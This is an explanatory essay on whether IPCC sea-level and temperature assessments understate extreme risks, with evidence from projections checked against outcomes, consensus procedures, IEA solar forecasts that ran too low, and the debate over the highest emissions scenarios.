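| Estimate | Medium confidence (m) | Low confidence (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile, 2100 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 83rd percentile, 2150 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

The dashed line in the IPCC's best-known graph of sea level shows the storyline. According to an IPCC data page, it traces the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence projections. Because the IPCC had low confidence in the whole distribution, the line can't be read as a level that the sea has a one-in-six chance of exceeding. The graph measures the rise from 1900, so about 20 centimetres of it has already happened.

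Rahmstorf welcomed the storyline. He compared giving only a likely range to telling people that the nuclear plant near their homes is 83% certain to work well, when they would also want to know about a small chance of disaster. But he wrote that the IPCC was only catching up with a 2017 US assessment, which had included an extreme scenario of 2.5 metres. US agencies dropped that scenario in 2022 because it had become less plausible.

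For *The curve*, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer (2024) followed the team that produced the graph through the whole assessment, the first time the IPCC had let outside researchers observe its process. Clase reports in *New study unveils the human and scientific dimensions of IPCC sea level* that they attended all four of the team's main meetings and held 71 interviews with the 18 lead authors of the sea-level chapter. The authors held strong and conflicting views about the new research on West Antarctica, and reviewers also pressed them. In ordinary science, O'Reilly told Clase, everyone would have waited for the debate to settle, but the deadline forced the authors to find a way to proceed.

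The graph's design helped people who disagreed about the chance of a collapse accept the same picture, because it did not require them to agree on a probability. The solid lines and shading show what the authors could project with some confidence, and the dashed line shows what they could not rule out. The authors made a detailed version with notes for scientists and a simpler one for policymakers.

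The ethnographers were not neutral observers, since one of them, Michael Oppenheimer, had publicly criticised the 2007 decision and led the sea-level chapter of the 2019 report. His experience probably helped him understand the arguments in the meetings, but it also gave him reason to regard the storyline as an improvement.

### Old projections and the sea since then

In the first years after the Third Assessment, the critics seemed clearly right. The assessment had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but Brysse and colleagues report that it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. They attribute part of the error to ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica.

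The older projections in the Second Assessment have been more accurate. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared them in 2025 with three decades of satellite measurements. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the most likely rise projected for the next 30 years was almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose 9. But the projected contribution from the ice sheets was more than 2 centimetres too low. Since the total was only about 1 centimetre too low, the other projected contributions must have been roughly a centimetre too high. The total was therefore close partly by luck, because these errors offset each other. It may become less accurate if the ice sheets' share of the rise keeps growing.

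The Fifth Assessment projected the separate contributions to sea level rise more accurately. Slangen and colleagues compared its projections with observations up to 2018 and found that the total rise and the contributions from seawater expansion, Greenland and Antarctica were all close to the centre of the projected ranges. Glaciers had contributed a little less than projected and water from the land a little more. The projections were less accurate for individual regions. *A comparison between regional sea level projections and observations* (2026) finds that they were too high in some places and too low in others, and that they tended to overestimate the rise from added water.

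These checks cannot show whether the upper end of the range for 2100 is right. Among the studies that Garner and colleagues compared, the 95th percentile ranges from 0.21 to 0.48 metres for 2050 and from 0.53 to 2.43 metres for 2100. Projections that differ by almost two metres in 2100 can therefore look similar for decades, and a good match with a dozen years of observations gives little basis for choosing between them.

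## Why consensus reports may understate extreme outcomes

The IPCC's 2007 sea-level projection left out a process that was more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it. In *Climate change prediction*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer propose that such choices tend to make projections too low, because scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one and so err on the side of least drama. They describe the bias as unintended, and suspect that it is stronger when a group has to agree on a text than when scientists work alone.

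Researchers have proposed some causes that would make a panel's numbers too low, and others that would hide the worst cases from readers while leaving every number correct.

### How a correct report can hide most of a risk

Suppose a town faces a 90% chance of losing 1 million to floods over the next decade and a 10% chance of losing 30 million. The median loss is 1 million. The mean is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 million

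More than three-quarters of the expected loss comes from the large flood, which the median doesn't reflect. Adding a likely range doesn't help, because the range can exclude outcomes with a combined probability of up to a third, and the large flood's probability is only a tenth. On the IPCC's scale, a panel could correctly write that the loss will "very likely" be 1 million.

Suppose the town can spend 2 million on a wall that stops the large flood. The wall costs twice the median damage, but it prevents an expected loss of 3 million and is worth building as long as the chance of the large flood is above one in 15. If experts disagree about whether that chance is 5% or 20%, the median stays at 1 million while the mean goes from 2.45 to 6.8 million, so the median doesn't reflect the disagreement that matters most to the town.

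Authors can avoid understating extreme outcomes by giving them a separate probability. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity and added that a value above 6°C was very unlikely. But when IPCC authors report a range, they most often choose the likely range, according to *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019).

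Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in the physical science report of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment. They treated "very likely" and "very unlikely" as equally certain. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were plain "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms made up no more than 8% in the summaries or the main text of the chapters. The researchers call the tone "remarkably conservative".

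The count measures tone, but it can't show that the authors understated anything. The IPCC lets authors state well-established findings as plain facts, without a confidence or likelihood term, so the count misses the most certain statements in the report. A finding stated as fact may also have many uncertain parts. The summary states outright that human and natural influences have together warmed the climate since the Industrial Revolution, but it gives confidence ratings for ten separate influences, and six are only low or medium. Authors also choose how wide to make a range, and the same evidence can support a "likely" narrow range or a "very likely" wide one.

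### The record behind the hypothesis

Brysse and colleagues relied on other researchers' comparisons of IPCC projections with outcomes, all published by 2009. In one, Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found that the world had warmed by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the range projected in the Third Assessment, and that the sea had risen much faster than projected. In another, a committee of the US National Research Council thought the IPCC might have been too conservative about emissions, surface temperature and sea level.

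A group of climate scientists also published *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* in 2009 to update the Fourth Assessment. It reported that temperatures matched the models, but that rainfall in wet regions and ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica had increased faster than expected. Summer Arctic sea ice had shrunk below the IPCC's worst case. None of the IPCC's projections had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

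This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviews used much of the same data and several of the quantities are connected. For example, an error in projecting ocean heat or ice loss leads to an error in projecting sea level. Emissions depend on economies and policies, which climate scientists do not claim to predict. The comparisons mostly cover less than two decades, and researchers may have been quicker to check quantities that were visibly changing fast. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they had only a small share of all climate projections to work with.

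Some of the cases Brysse and colleagues discuss don't fit the pattern of understatement. On hurricanes, they found the IPCC slightly more forceful than a group of ten specialists with a wide range of views. The First Assessment, published in 1990, projected more warming and a higher sea level than occurred, according to a 2008 comparison by Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist. Its business-as-usual scenario projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade, while the observed 0.33°C in 16 years comes to about 0.2°C a decade. The emissions it assumed may explain some of the excess. Brysse and colleagues report this result, but they find their pattern in "the most recent three assessments", which excludes the first of the four published by then.

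### Restraint as a professional habit

Scientists expect one another to be detached and moderate, and Brysse and colleagues argue that this makes them uneasy about results that provoke strong feelings. A scientist who predicts a catastrophe risks looking emotional and losing colleagues' trust. Standard statistical tests encourage the same caution, because they set a high bar for accepting an effect and do less to avoid missing a real one. That is sensible when a theory can wait ten years for better data, but it is a poor fit for a town that must decide now how high to build its flood wall.

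The 1980s dispute over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs is the best evidence that scientists' habit of favouring less dramatic explanations does not depend on politics, because no industry had a stake in it. Anthony Hallam, a geologist who opposed the idea, found it more satisfying to look for familiar causes on Earth first. Dale Russell, a palaeontologist, wrote that a colleague faced with a catastrophic explanation would probably favour whichever hypothesis fitted the data with "minimum astonishment". Nineteenth-century geologists had come to associate sudden catastrophes with miracles and biblical floods, and to see gradual change as a mark of serious science.

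But the meteorite hypothesis was new as well as dramatic, and scientists resist most new ideas. The example therefore cannot show whether geologists resisted it because it was new or because it was dramatic.

In 2005, researchers ran a very large number of simplified climate models on many separate computers and found a probability of nearly 5% that climate sensitivity was above 8°C. Brysse and colleagues note that the Fourth Assessment did little to explore what such a high value would mean. Later evidence has favoured those who doubted values that high, since the Sixth Assessment's very likely range ends at 5°C. That evidence wasn't available in 2007, so the Fourth Assessment may have been right partly by luck.

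### When a warning doesn't come true

In January 1992, NASA scientists measured very high levels of chlorine monoxide above the Arctic, a sign that chlorine was ready to destroy ozone when sunlight returned in spring. On 3 February the agency warned in a press release that an ozone hole like the one over Antarctica could open that year. But the late winter was warmer than expected, so the icy clouds on which the main reactions take place did not form, and there was no hole.

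The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf and claimed that some people at the agency had wanted to create a panic for ideological reasons. The *Wall Street Journal* called the episode a blow to NASA's credibility, and a scientist at another US government agency hinted that it was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010–11, after unusually long cold in the upper atmosphere, Arctic ozone fell to the lowest level on record, and the resulting hole was comparable to some over Antarctica.

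NASA had warned only that an ozone hole could form, and its chemistry was right. If the chance was one in three, two out of three such warnings would look like false alarms even though the scientists had judged the risk correctly. Critics who attack every warning that doesn't come true will therefore discourage well-founded warnings too.

Brysse and colleagues held open-ended interviews with ozone and ice-sheet scientists between 2008 and 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the figures the IPCC published. Neil Harris, who contributed to the Second and Third Assessments, thought every IPCC report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He partly blamed the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, for making later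 authors more cautious.

These are two people's recollections, and only Harris is described as a contributor to the IPCC's work. But his explanation resembles what psychologists call seepage, in which scientists adopt more cautious language because outsiders keep accusing them of alarmism. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues think seepage may be the main reason the IPCC's physical science group understates climate change, although they cannot test that by counting terms.

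Brysse and colleagues do not think outside attacks fully explain the understatement. The worst attacks were in the United States, while IPCC authors come from all over the world, and some scientists respond to pressure by defending their position more firmly. They think the attacks reinforce authors' professional habit of understatement. They knew of no case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

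The pressure on authors is less one-sided than it was in 1992. After 2007, scientists publicly criticised the IPCC for understating sea-level rise, and the Sixth Assessment included a storyline for much faster ice loss. If understating a risk can now embarrass an author as well as raising a false alarm, this source of bias should have weakened.

### Agreement among authors and approval by governments

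Panels that need everyone's agreement lose information about extremes. Suppose five authors put the chance of very rapid ice loss at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30%. The average is 9.6%, but the strongest warning all five would sign is "at least 1%". All five would also sign "at most 30%", and a panel that printed both statements would convey the disagreement honestly. The report is biased towards reassurance only if the panel requires unanimity for the warning and leaves out the upper limit.

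Earlier researchers noted that consensus procedures tend to obscure extreme outcomes and outlying views. Brysse and colleagues add that these procedures obscure high outcomes more than low ones, but their main example of a panel doing this is the 2007 decision on ice flow. Disagreement among authors doesn't always remove the high end. In 2021, the assessment's authors had two conflicting sets of Antarctic results and used the outer limits of both.

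Governments also influence the wording of consensus reports. In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week going through the summary of the IPCC's synthesis report line by line. Major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, succeeded in weakening the message, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which drew on a published record of the talks.

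A much larger comparison of IPCC texts suggests the opposite. Each working group publishes a technical summary as well as a Summary for Policymakers (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023*, 2023). *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used large language models to compare the two summaries in all six assessments, and then to compare the policymakers' summaries with coverage in ten US and UK news outlets, scoring about 114,000 matched pairs of claims. In both comparisons, the wording moved towards the severe end of the source's range, mainly because writers emphasised the larger numbers.

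The shift is small. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke explains that three language models scored each pair from −2 to +2, and that the policymakers' summaries shifted by an average of 4 to 13% of the maximum, or about 0.1 to 0.3 points. The scores from all three models showed a shift in the same direction, though the models may share some tendencies. The study is still a working paper, and Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC, calls the findings preliminary.

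The scores also cannot isolate the effect of governments, because the lead authors draft the summary before delegates amend it. The draft may have been more severe than the technical summary, and governments may have softened it only part of the way to that level.

Pielke believes the study by Galiani and colleagues refutes the idea of erring on the side of least drama. But the study compared one text with another, while Brysse and colleagues compared projections with outcomes. A summary can stress the top of a range that is itself too low, as the Fourth Assessment's may have done. That summary shifted further towards the severe end than any other, yet the assessment's sea-level range left out faster ice flow. Galiani and colleagues' study does count against a broader suspicion that IPCC findings become milder at every step on their way to the public.

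### Little research on severe warming

A panel that assesses published research has little to report about outcomes that few people have studied. Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, tried to measure this gap. They searched the Fifth Assessment's three main reports, and the special reports published up to 2020, for every temperature given in degrees Celsius. They compared the frequency of each temperature with the probability of that much warming, taken from a 2015 book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman.

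At a carbon dioxide concentration of 700 parts per million, warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but made up just over 10% of temperature mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10% probability but made up under 1% of mentions. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C.

The 10% figure predates the Sixth Assessment but is still roughly compatible with it. A concentration of 700 ppm is two and a half times the pre-industrial level, or about 1.3 doublings, so 6°C of eventual warming would require a climate sensitivity of about 4.5°C. If the probability outside the Sixth Assessment's ranges is split evenly between the high and low ends, at most 17% lies above 4°C and at most 5% above 5°C.

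The size of the gap depends much more on the concentration. The 1.5°C mentions come partly from a special report that governments requested in 2015. When Jehn and colleagues left that report out, mentions and probabilities roughly matched at 550 parts per million, the level they expected if governments carried out all their stated policies and plans. The mismatch at 700 parts per million is therefore a concern if those plans fail.

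Counting mentions of temperatures is also a crude way to measure research. One of the reports mentioned 8°C three times, but two of those mentions concerned local warming in the Arctic and the water temperature that suits salmon. Such false hits overstate the coverage of severe warming. But many impact studies use the highest emissions scenario, and the search misses any that name the scenario without giving a temperature. Jehn and colleagues also point out that the Fifth Assessment itself said there were few numerical estimates of the total impact of warming above 3°C.

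*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) found that the first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to temperatures above and below 2°C, and that the shift towards lower ones began with the fifth. Scientists valued restraint long before that, so restraint alone cannot explain the change. The timing suggests that governments' temperature targets were a cause. Governments adopted the goal of limiting warming to 2°C in 2010 and added 1.5°C as an aspiration in 2015. They wanted to know how to meet these targets and what meeting them would achieve, and researchers and the IPCC answered those questions.

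### An alarming claim that passed review

The most famous mistake in an IPCC report exaggerated the danger. The Fourth Assessment's claim that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035 was rated "very likely", although the intended date was about three centuries away, according to Herrando-Pérez and colleagues.

A wrong date differs from a biased judgement, and one mistake in thousands of pages can't outweigh a pattern. But it does show that authors don't always hold dramatic claims to a higher standard, since this one stayed in after reviewers had questioned it. The mistake also came from Working Group II, while Brysse and colleagues base their case mostly on Working Group I. The two groups draw on different disciplines and may differ in how readily they accept alarming findings.

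The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, ran the inquiry that followed and reported in August 2010. It judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that Working Group II had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them. It recommended closer checks on how authors respond to reviewers, and told the IPCC to give numerical probabilities only when there was enough evidence for them.

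That advice would have kept authors from attaching "very likely" to the 2035 date. It also gives them a reason to offer no number for a poorly understood catastrophe, and readers may take the missing number to mean the risk is negligible. The Council asked authors to document the range of scientific views they considered. This could reduce the danger if they also included the severe views in the summary.

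### Telling a directional bias from ordinary caution

A cautious panel is slow to change its last estimate whether the new evidence is good news or bad, while a panel with a directional bias resists only bad news. The two are hard to tell apart in a warming world because much of the surprising evidence points to faster change, so a panel that resisted all surprises would also end up with estimates that were too low. Brysse and colleagues make the distinction harder to draw by defining their hypothesis in terms of conclusions that are surprising, dramatic or alarming, as if these always went together.

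Comparing how the IPCC treats reassuring and alarming findings helps test whether it favors one over the other. In 2013 several studies pointed to a low climate sensitivity, and the IPCC lowered the bottom of its range in the next edition. It kept the alarming 2016 result on ice-cliff collapse out of its likely ranges for sea level. These decisions suggest a bias toward reassuring findings, but an even-handed panel might have made them too, because the low sensitivity estimates came from several studies of observed warming, while the evidence for collapsing cliffs came mostly from one model. In 2021 the IPCC's tests of climate models also counted against models with low sensitivity as well as those with very high sensitivity.

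A fairer test would match studies by quality before anyone looked at how a panel had treated them. Researchers could also give two groups of experts the same invented study, with the result reversed for one group, and ask how much each would change its estimate. If the experts changed their estimates more for good news than for equally surprising bad news, ordinary caution could not explain the difference.

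Another test is to compare projections with outcomes. Suppose a panel publishes 30 independent projections, each with a range meant to have a two-thirds chance of containing the true value. The invented numbers below show what different faults would look like.

| Panel | Outcome more severe than the range | Inside the range | Less severe than the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 5 | 20 | 5 |
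| Ranges too wide | 2 | 26 | 2 |
| Ranges too narrow | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Biased towards reassurance | 10 | 18 | 2 |

The biased panel's ranges contain almost the right number of outcomes, so someone who checked only the total would notice little wrong. The bias shows in the direction of the misses. If misses were equally likely on either side, ten or more out of 12 would fall on the severe side only about 2% of the time.

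Real climate projections share models, scenarios and often authors, so 30 of them would provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent projections. Researchers would also have to choose the projections before looking up the outcomes, to avoid the selection problem in the existing reviews.

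## Growth assumptions in projections of solar power, emissions and population

Energy analysts and demographers have more finished projections to compare with outcomes than climate scientists, who have few, because they publish new ones every year or two and can soon check them against actual solar installations and births. Their projections have included large errors in both directions, and several of the largest came from assumptions about growth rates.

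### Solar projections that levelled off

Solar capacity is the power that panels can deliver in full sun, measured in gigawatts (GW). Annual additions are the capacity installed in one year. If additions stay flat, total capacity rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth slows.

In its main scenario, the IEA's 2017 *World Energy Outlook* projected that the world would add an average of about 74 GW of solar a year until 2040, about the same as in 2016. The Current Policies Scenario of the 2025 edition projected an average of 540 GW a year until 2035, which pv magazine described as stalling at around the level of 2024. In eight years the analysts had raised the starting level sevenfold to match the latest data, but they still projected that annual additions would stay flat. In 2025 the world added 605 GW, 12% more than the year before, according to pv magazine USA (2026).

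| IEA report | Projected solar growth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook, 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | reached in January 2015 |
| Outlook, 2017 | about 74 GW a year to 2040 | almost 100 GW in 2017, 540 GW in 2024 |
| *Renewables*, 2022 | about 1,500 GW over 2022–2027 | passed in 2025 |
| Outlook, 2023 | 500 GW in 2030 | 540 GW in 2024 |
| Outlook, 2025 | 540 GW a year to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |

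The first comparison comes from Metayer, Breyer and Fell (2015), who reviewed the agency's early solar projections. The pattern is now familiar and is the subject of a book, which Hannam (2026) reported on in *Chart of the Day* in November.

In December 2022 the IEA raised its five-year forecast for renewable power by almost 30%, its largest upward revision until then. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imported gas expensive and unreliable, and China, the European Union and the United States had adopted stronger policies. A year earlier, Carbon Brief had reported a 25% increase in the wind and solar forecast. The new forecast had solar additions averaging about 250 GW a year, well above any previous year's additions, but the world installed the forecast's six-year total in under four years.

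Wrongly assuming that annual additions will stay flat causes a small error over one year but a large one over ten. If additions stay at 605 GW a year, the world will install 6,050 GW between 2026 and 2035. If they keep growing by 12% a year, it will install about 11,900 GW, almost twice as much. But additions can't grow at that rate forever, because people need only so much electricity, so a projected plateau will eventually be right.

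### Three decades of outlooks

*Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (Lopez et al., 2025) compares the IEA's outlooks with what happened between 1993 and 2022. It separates scenarios based on current policy from normative ones, in which analysts start from a goal, such as the Paris Agreement's, and work out how the energy system could reach it. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* summarises the paper's data and adds his own interpretation.

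The policy-based scenarios came close on total world energy demand but did worse on coal power. The 2006 to 2008 editions projected enormous growth in coal power, but the analysts had cut that projection substantially by 2010, and they cut it sharply again between 2020 and 2022.

The world has installed far more solar power than the normative scenarios included. By contrast, it has generated less nuclear power since 2010 than in any of these scenarios. Total energy demand flattened from about 2020 in the scenarios, but actual demand kept rising.

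The projections of total demand were good, but total demand was the easiest of these quantities to project. It rose in almost a straight line, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic, so simply extending that line would have worked nearly as well. Solar power grew by a large percentage each year, so a straight-line projection from any point soon fell too low. Errors for separate fuels may also have cancelled out in the total, as the errors in the 1990s sea-level projections did.

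### Why the solar figures were too low

One likely cause is an assumption that solar panels would stay expensive. Manufacturers learn as they produce more, and the price of panels has historically fallen by roughly 20% each time the world's total capacity doubled. If that continues,

new price = old price × 0.8^(number of doublings)

If the price of solar panels falls 20% with each doubling of capacity, an analyst who expects one doubling in a decade will project a 20% fall. Capacity in fact doubled about four times between 2010 and 2020, which implies a 59% fall. The error reinforces itself because underestimating installations keeps the projected price high, which in turn lowers projected installations.

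Growth limits built into the models may also explain the low projections. A model that always picks the cheapest technology would unrealistically switch the whole world to it as soon as it became slightly cheaper than the rest, so modellers cap how fast each technology can spread or add costs as its share of the grid rises. The right cap is hard to choose. Suppose a modeller in 2016 had let annual solar additions grow by at most 5% a year, which would be generous for power stations that take years to build. The model would have projected at most 109 GW of additions in 2024. Actual additions grew by about 28% a year and reached 540 GW.

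A third possible explanation is that the projections counted only policies already in force. Governments subsidised solar power heavily in its early years, usually through schemes with an end date. Analysts therefore had to assume that each scheme would expire, although governments often renewed them or brought in new ones.

Policy can't be the whole explanation, because solar additions were also too low in the normative scenarios, which include much stronger climate policies than governments adopted. If policy had been the only problem, these scenarios should have had too much solar, as they had too much nuclear. *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (Creutzig et al., 2017), which covers the wider family of models used in climate research, concludes that both rapid learning by manufacturers and policies aimed specifically at solar drove its growth. The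 normative scenarios also depended on what analysts thought solar would cost and how fast it could grow, even if they are read as showing just one way to reach a goal, with more nuclear and less solar.

Solar projections sometimes start from too low an estimate of existing capacity. The IEA estimates that Africa imported about 60 GW of solar equipment from China between 2020 and 2025, while official records show less than half as much new capacity, according to Mail & Guardian's *Global energy crisis sharpens Africa's push for electricity access* (2026). Satellite images showed over 50% more large solar plants than the records contain, but a gap of almost 30 GW remained after the agency allowed for them. Some of the panels may now be in warehouses or other countries. In 2025, imports exceeded recorded installations by about 16 GW, less than 3% of the solar capacity added worldwide that year.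 Missing records therefore matter greatly for projections of African electricity but explain almost none of the error in global solar projections.

### Are they forecasts?

The IEA's standing reply is that no scenario in the outlook is a forecast. This is a fair answer where governments later adopted policies that a scenario had left out. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) argues in its title for a different use of such models. Scenarios can also affect their own accuracy, because a ministry that reads about a coming solar boom may build the power lines that make it possible.

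Readers use the IEA's scenarios as forecasts, and the agency gives them reason to. Its *World Energy Outlook 2025* calls the outlook "the most authoritative source of global energy analysis and projections". *Unpacking IEA's World Energy Outlook 2017*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center, described the main scenario as "a likely global energy trajectory". When the 2025 edition came out, many readers wanted to know which scenario was the most likely, according to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*. The IPCC also used a scenario this way in 2021, when it cited the Stated Policies Scenario in judging very high emissions to be unlikely.

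Campaigners on both sides also treat the scenarios as forecasts when they argue over whether the projections are realistic. In the 2025 edition's Current Policies Scenario, demand for fossil fuels keeps rising until 2050. Eco-Business' *More fossil fuels by 2050* reported that the agency "has forecasted" the rise after nearly a year of American pressure to play down renewables. Sieminski's *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, a critique published by a group that wants more "energy realism" in the agency's models, welcomed the same edition as a "consequential recalibration".

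The reply also doesn't apply to the IEA's annual *Renewables* report, which looks about five years ahead and which the agency calls a forecast. The 2022 revision came from that series. Errors in these reports are therefore better evidence of under-reaction than errors in the long-term outlook, although policies also changed during those years.

### The newest projections

The agency can also revise its *Renewables* forecasts down. In October 2025 it lowered its solar forecast to around 3,600 gigawatts (GW) of new capacity worldwide between 2025 and 2030 (pv magazine USA, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). It cut the forecast for the United States by almost 40% and the forecast for China by only 5%, but the cut for China was nearly as large in gigawatts (PV Tech, *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*). The agency's forecast of almost 600 GW for 2025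 was nearly exact, though it was made with only three months of the year left. The agency expected additions to fall to a little over 500 GW in 2026 (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, for both figures).

In its November 2026 report, the IEA again forecasts 3.6 TW of new solar capacity, now for 2026 to 2031, according to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). That averages 600 GW a year, the same as in 2025. The forecast for all renewables is also flat, at almost 4,800 GW over six years, or almost 800 GW a year, compared with 800 GW in 2025 according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). By the IEA's account, the six-year total is still almost 60% higher than in the previous six years, because additions in most of those years were much lower.

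The latest flat forecast reflects a policy change in China, which has replaced guaranteed terms for new projects with auctions. WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026) reports that the IEA expects China's share of new renewable capacity to fall from over 60% in 2025 to an average of 53%. If total annual additions stay flat, additions would fall by at least 12% in China and rise by at least 17% in the rest of the world. That may well happen, but analysts also had reasons for forecasting the earlier plateaus, so grid planners would be wise to prepare for more solar than the IEA forecasts.

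In the Stated Policies Scenario of the IEA's 2026 outlook, solar panels generate more electricity than coal plants by 2035 (Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*). Solar generated about 8% of the world's electricity in 2025. Evans and Viisainen (2024) found in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030* that solar became the largest single source by 2033 in the 2024 edition, so the agency's view has not changed much on this measure.

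### The top of the emissions range

Climate modellers use scenarios of future carbon dioxide emissions supplied by energy analysts and economists. The IPCC's assessments have used a new family of scenarios about once a decade. The table gives the highest main scenario in each family and its approximate carbon dioxide emissions in 2100. The world now emits about 40 billion tonnes a year.

| Family | Main use | Highest scenario | Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) |
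|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Second Assessment | IS92e | 130 |
| 2000 | Third and Fourth | A1FI and A2 | 105 |
| 2011 | Fifth | RCP8.5 | 105 |
| 2017 | Sixth | SSP5-8.5 | 125 |

The "8.5" in RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 is the extra energy trapped in 2100, in watts per square metre. SSP5-8.5 reaches that level with more carbon dioxide than RCP8.5 but less of other greenhouse gases such as methane.

In all these scenarios, emissions in 2100 are far above today's. In RCP8.5 this is mainly because coal use grows about fivefold by the end of the century. Its designers worked during a coal boom. World coal use rose by more than half in the decade to 2012, mostly in China, and the IEA's outlooks of 2006 to 2008 also projected steep growth in coal power. The boom then ended, and Pielke points out that the agency had already cut its coal projection by 2010, a year before RCP8.5 appeared in a journal. Seven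 years later, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi published a detailed critique of scenarios that assumed a return to coal. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022), which cites their work, notes that the highest scenarios might need coal from Antarctica, where an international treaty forbids mining.

The same paper suggests a political reason why growth assumptions can stay too high. In every family of scenarios, poor countries' incomes catch up with rich countries'. Governments approve IPCC reports, and a government that accepted a projection of economic stagnation in its own country might seem to be admitting failure. This explanation is plausible, but the paper offers no direct evidence that governments insisted on faster projected growth.

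### The dispute over "business as usual"

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, two climate researchers, argued in *Nature* in January 2020 that scientists were misusing the RCP8.5 scenario. Its designers meant it to represent the high end of possible outcomes without climate policy, around the 90th percentile of the scenarios published at the time. But many researchers who studied the effects of climate change, and journalists, called it "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of carrying on as before.

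RCP8.5 was easy to mistake for a business-as-usual forecast. The 2011 family had only four pathways, and researchers who wanted to show the benefits of climate policy needed one without any. RCP8.5 was the obvious choice, and it also gave the most striking contrast. The Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, which set out the previous family, deliberately gave no scenario a probability, so no official figure contradicted the "business as usual" label.

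Hausfather and Peters thought current policies would lead to warming of about 3°C by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C under the highest scenario. They relied partly on the IEA's projections, in which coal use stayed roughly level. They argued that calling 5°C the default exaggerates the benefits of any given policy and makes cutting emissions look so hard that people may give up. They asked researchers who use the highest scenario to label it an unlikely worst case and to run more plausible scenarios alongside it.

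Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the scenario, closer than to any of the other three, and that it would remain the best match until mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that emissions from fossil fuels were already below the scenario's, and that the match depended on high and very uncertain estimates of emissions from cleared land. In any case, a match up to 2020 is weak evidence about coal use in 2080, because the four pathways differ little in their first 15 years.

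Other reasons for keeping the scenario are stronger. Thawing permafrost and dying forests could release carbon dioxide that energy analysts have not counted, so atmospheric levels could match those in RCP8.5 even if people burned less coal. Strong warming also makes a model's response easier to distinguish from ordinary weather variation, and reusing one scenario lets scientists compare new models with old ones. These are good reasons to run the scenario, but not to call it business as usual. The IPCC took roughly this position in 2021, when it kept SSP5-8.5 and described its likelihood as low.

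The IEA's latest figures support Hausfather and Peters on the main point. Under the Current Policies Scenario in the 2026 outlook, emissions stay at around 38 billion tonnes a year until 2050, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite*. Under SSP5-8.5, by contrast, they roughly double by then. Down To Earth puts the resulting warming under the IEA scenario at 2.9°C by 2100, close to the 3°C in Hausfather and Peters's 2020 article. Emissions could be lower if the IEA is still underestimating solar power, or higher if the world uses more energy than the agency expects.

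### A lower ceiling for the next assessment

Van Vuuren (2026) describes the scenarios that climate modellers will run for the Seventh Assessment. The design proposal from CMIP (2024), the project in which modelling centres run the same experiments, had seven scenarios, from "very low" to "high". Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives three reasons why the highest scenario is now below SSP5-8.5: recent emissions have followed a middle path, renewable energy has become cheap and spread faster than expected, and governments have begun to carry out climate policies, if only to a limited extent.

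The size of the cut depends on the data used. Dayboro Weather Research's *The Quiet Revision, Part Two* (2026), from a local Australian weather site, used the public files to calculate total fossil emissions up to 2100. It got 7,380 billion tonnes for SSP5-8.5, 4,349 for the new high scenario in the April draft and 3,438 in the final July version. That would put the final high scenario at less than half of SSP5-8.5. Nobody seems to have checked these figures independently, but they agree with the university's account on the direction of the change.

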